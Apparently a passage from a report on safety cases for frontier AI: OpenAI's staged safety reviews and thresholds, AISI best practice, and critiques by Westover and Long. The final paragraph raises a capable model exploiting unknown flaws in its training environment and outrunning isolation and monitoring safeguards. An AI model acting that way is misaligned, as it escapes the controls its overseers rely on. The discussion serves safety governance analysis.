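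By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, but OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them and an independent challenger would have to take them on trust.

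Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues analysed. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* set out the practices that the institute considers most urgent for developers. AISI does not seek to make them mandatory, but says that best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

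Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes using safety cases to decide how fast AI development should proceed, arguing that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve, and companies could continue dangerous work with the reviewers' approval. The Nimrod review shows that this can happen even with a familiar aircraft. Westover also objects that blocking deployment may come too late and does nothing about stolen research. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the timing objection because they apply during training.

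The system boundary causes another difficulty. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers normally fix this boundary and the operating conditions before arguing that a system is safe. He doubts that these methods carry over to highly capable AI without progress on unsolved scientific questions. The file-permission agent has four actions, so its boundary is clear. A model that can find unknown flaws in its training environment may have actions that nobody has listed. OpenAI now combines isolation with monitoring and other safeguards. A safety case can record the assumption that these safeguards will hold against a more capable model, but the evidence for that assumption comes mostly from tests on existing models.
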